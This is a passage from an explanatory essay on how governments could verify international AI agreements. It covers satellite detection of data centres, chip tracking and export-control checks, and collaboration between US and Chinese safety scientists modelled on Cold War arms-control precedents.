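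Hidden data centres are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually find a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, because it needs large and unusual cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government actively concealed it.

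Governments could check compliance with a treaty limit on the largest training runs reasonably easily. But they could not use satellites to enforce a limit as low as the threshold in the American cloud rule of November 2026, which applies from about 760 H200s (each with the same processing power as an H100).

Inspectors could also follow chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could keep track of new chips. Rival blocs would gradually make this tracking harder. If China built a complete supply chain of its own, records from TSMC and ASML would no longer cover most of the world's advanced chips, and inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

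Export controls may nevertheless help to develop tools for monitoring an international agreement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where a chip is, who uses it and for what, which they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They focus on enforcing American controls, but note that the same methods could help to monitor such an agreement. Better checks might also allow Washington to replace some bans with supervised sales.

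Most of this research deals with what is technically possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, a sensible assumption given what it could gain. It may be harder to tell whether either government would admit the other's inspectors at all.

### Scientists who already work together

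The United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed some of their methods for checking arms agreements. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to check it. As part of that work, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Chinese scientists have a better starting point because many of them already publish together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and remained so for the rest of the period they studied, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

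The International Dialogues on AI Safety have also brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023. The Beijing meeting recommended red lines for AI development. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and influenced several treaties, including the test ban.

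The comparison is generous so far, since the AI meetings have produced no treaty. But the Chinese participants have some standing at home. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who signed the statements from the first three meetings, also helps lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Such joint work depends on rules that let scientists cooperate. Before working with a Chinese colleague, an American researcher may already have to check sanctions lists, the colleague's military links and the Commerce Department's list of controlled technologies. Each addition to those lists makes a shared safety project harder to start.
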